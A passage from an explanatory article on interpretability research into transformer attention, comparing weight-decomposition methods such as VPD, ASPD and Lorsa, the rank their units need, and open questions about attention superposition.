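Rank-1 parts work here even though rank-1 features failed in QK diagonalisation. One possible reason is that any query part can interact with any key part, which gives 15 × 48 = 720 possible pairs in this layer. In QK diagonalisation, each query feature has only one partner, so a query part that interacts with two key parts would need a second copy. The model is also small, and the researchers examined only a few behaviours in detail.

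The decomposition isn't very robust, either. The KL divergence between the new and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, and 25 after 160 steps. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts ruins the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessary, but they don't know how much is enough.

#### A larger model

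*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies this approach to an 8-billion-parameter model. Its method, ASPD, learns features of the activations and parts of the weights together, so that each feature switches on one part. ASPD trains the parts to reproduce the weight matrix's output, which is easier than working back from the model's final output.

ASPD was applied to one attention output matrix in Qwen3 8B. A language model saw four texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 57% of the time for ASPD's parts and 22% for VPD's, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the parts linked to a particular feature also changed that feature much more selectively than removing random parts did.

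These results are promising, but the output matrix affects only what heads write, not where they attend. ASPD also drops VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Its parts may therefore describe the matrix's output well without being the pieces the model uses.

Cao and colleagues decomposed query and key matrices in GPT-2 small. In induction head 5.5, one query part responds to names and one key part to tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. In inhibition head 8.6, removing another pair suppressed the attention that the IOI circuit depends on. The researchers acknowledge that the parts are sometimes too coarse. The pair in head 5.5, for example, matches names with tokens that follow names but doesn't distinguish between two earlier names, so other parts must supply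 that information.

### How many dimensions does a unit need?

The methods make quite different assumptions about rank.

| Method | What a unit writes | How it selects tokens | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement layer | Rank as low as possible | Rank as low as possible | Not reported |
| Attention-output SAE | Rank 1 | Takes the output as given | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Multitoken transcoder | Rank 1 | Mixes the model's own patterns | 18 layers |
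| Lorsa | Rank 1 | Learned QK matrix of rank up to d_head | Llama 3.1 8B |
| QK diagonalisation | Not covered | Rank 1 at first, then higher | Not reported |
| VPD | Rank-1 parts | Pairs of rank-1 parts | 67 million parameters |
| ASPD | Rank-1 parts | Pairs of rank-1 parts | Qwen3 8B (output matrix only) |

Luger and colleagues criticise attention-output SAEs, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa for combining rank-1 outputs with high-rank QK matrices. Rank-1 outputs split a behaviour such as copying into many units, even if it would be easier to understand as one. Lorsa's separate induction heads for "you", last names and abbreviations are probably an example. The methods also leave the hardest part of the problem unsolved, because the attention patterns still come from high-rank QK matrices.

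They suspect that no sum of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head well. Most units may need a rank of 2 to 6, a range in which researchers have already interpreted features. The order of items in a list would fit this range, since it took two or three dimensions in the models that Lee and colleagues studied. Or some units may need a rank close to d_head, which would make them very hard to visualise or reason about. The answer selection head may be one of them, and the theorem about nearest-neighbour search gives a reason to expect that some kinds of matching can't be reduced to a few dimensions.

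Researchers are also still unsure how often attention superposition occurs. In a 2025 update, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they were "more confident" that models have it, across both heads and layers. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that update, still suspected that it exists but reported no confirmed example in a real language model. These positions are compatible because the 2025 claim relied on average performance over many features, while a confirmed example requires a specific case.

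They want an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Lorsa's unit for "you" doesn't qualify, because both of the original heads are recognisable induction heads on their own. The previous-token behaviour that VPD found in several heads probably doesn't either, since most of those heads visibly attend to recent tokens without any decomposition.

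Luger and colleagues also propose a more modest experiment on polysemanticity. Someone could take a head like the line-width head, find weights for three smaller heads that each perform one of its behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Reducing the rank of each smaller head until it stopped working would then measure how many dimensions each behaviour needs.
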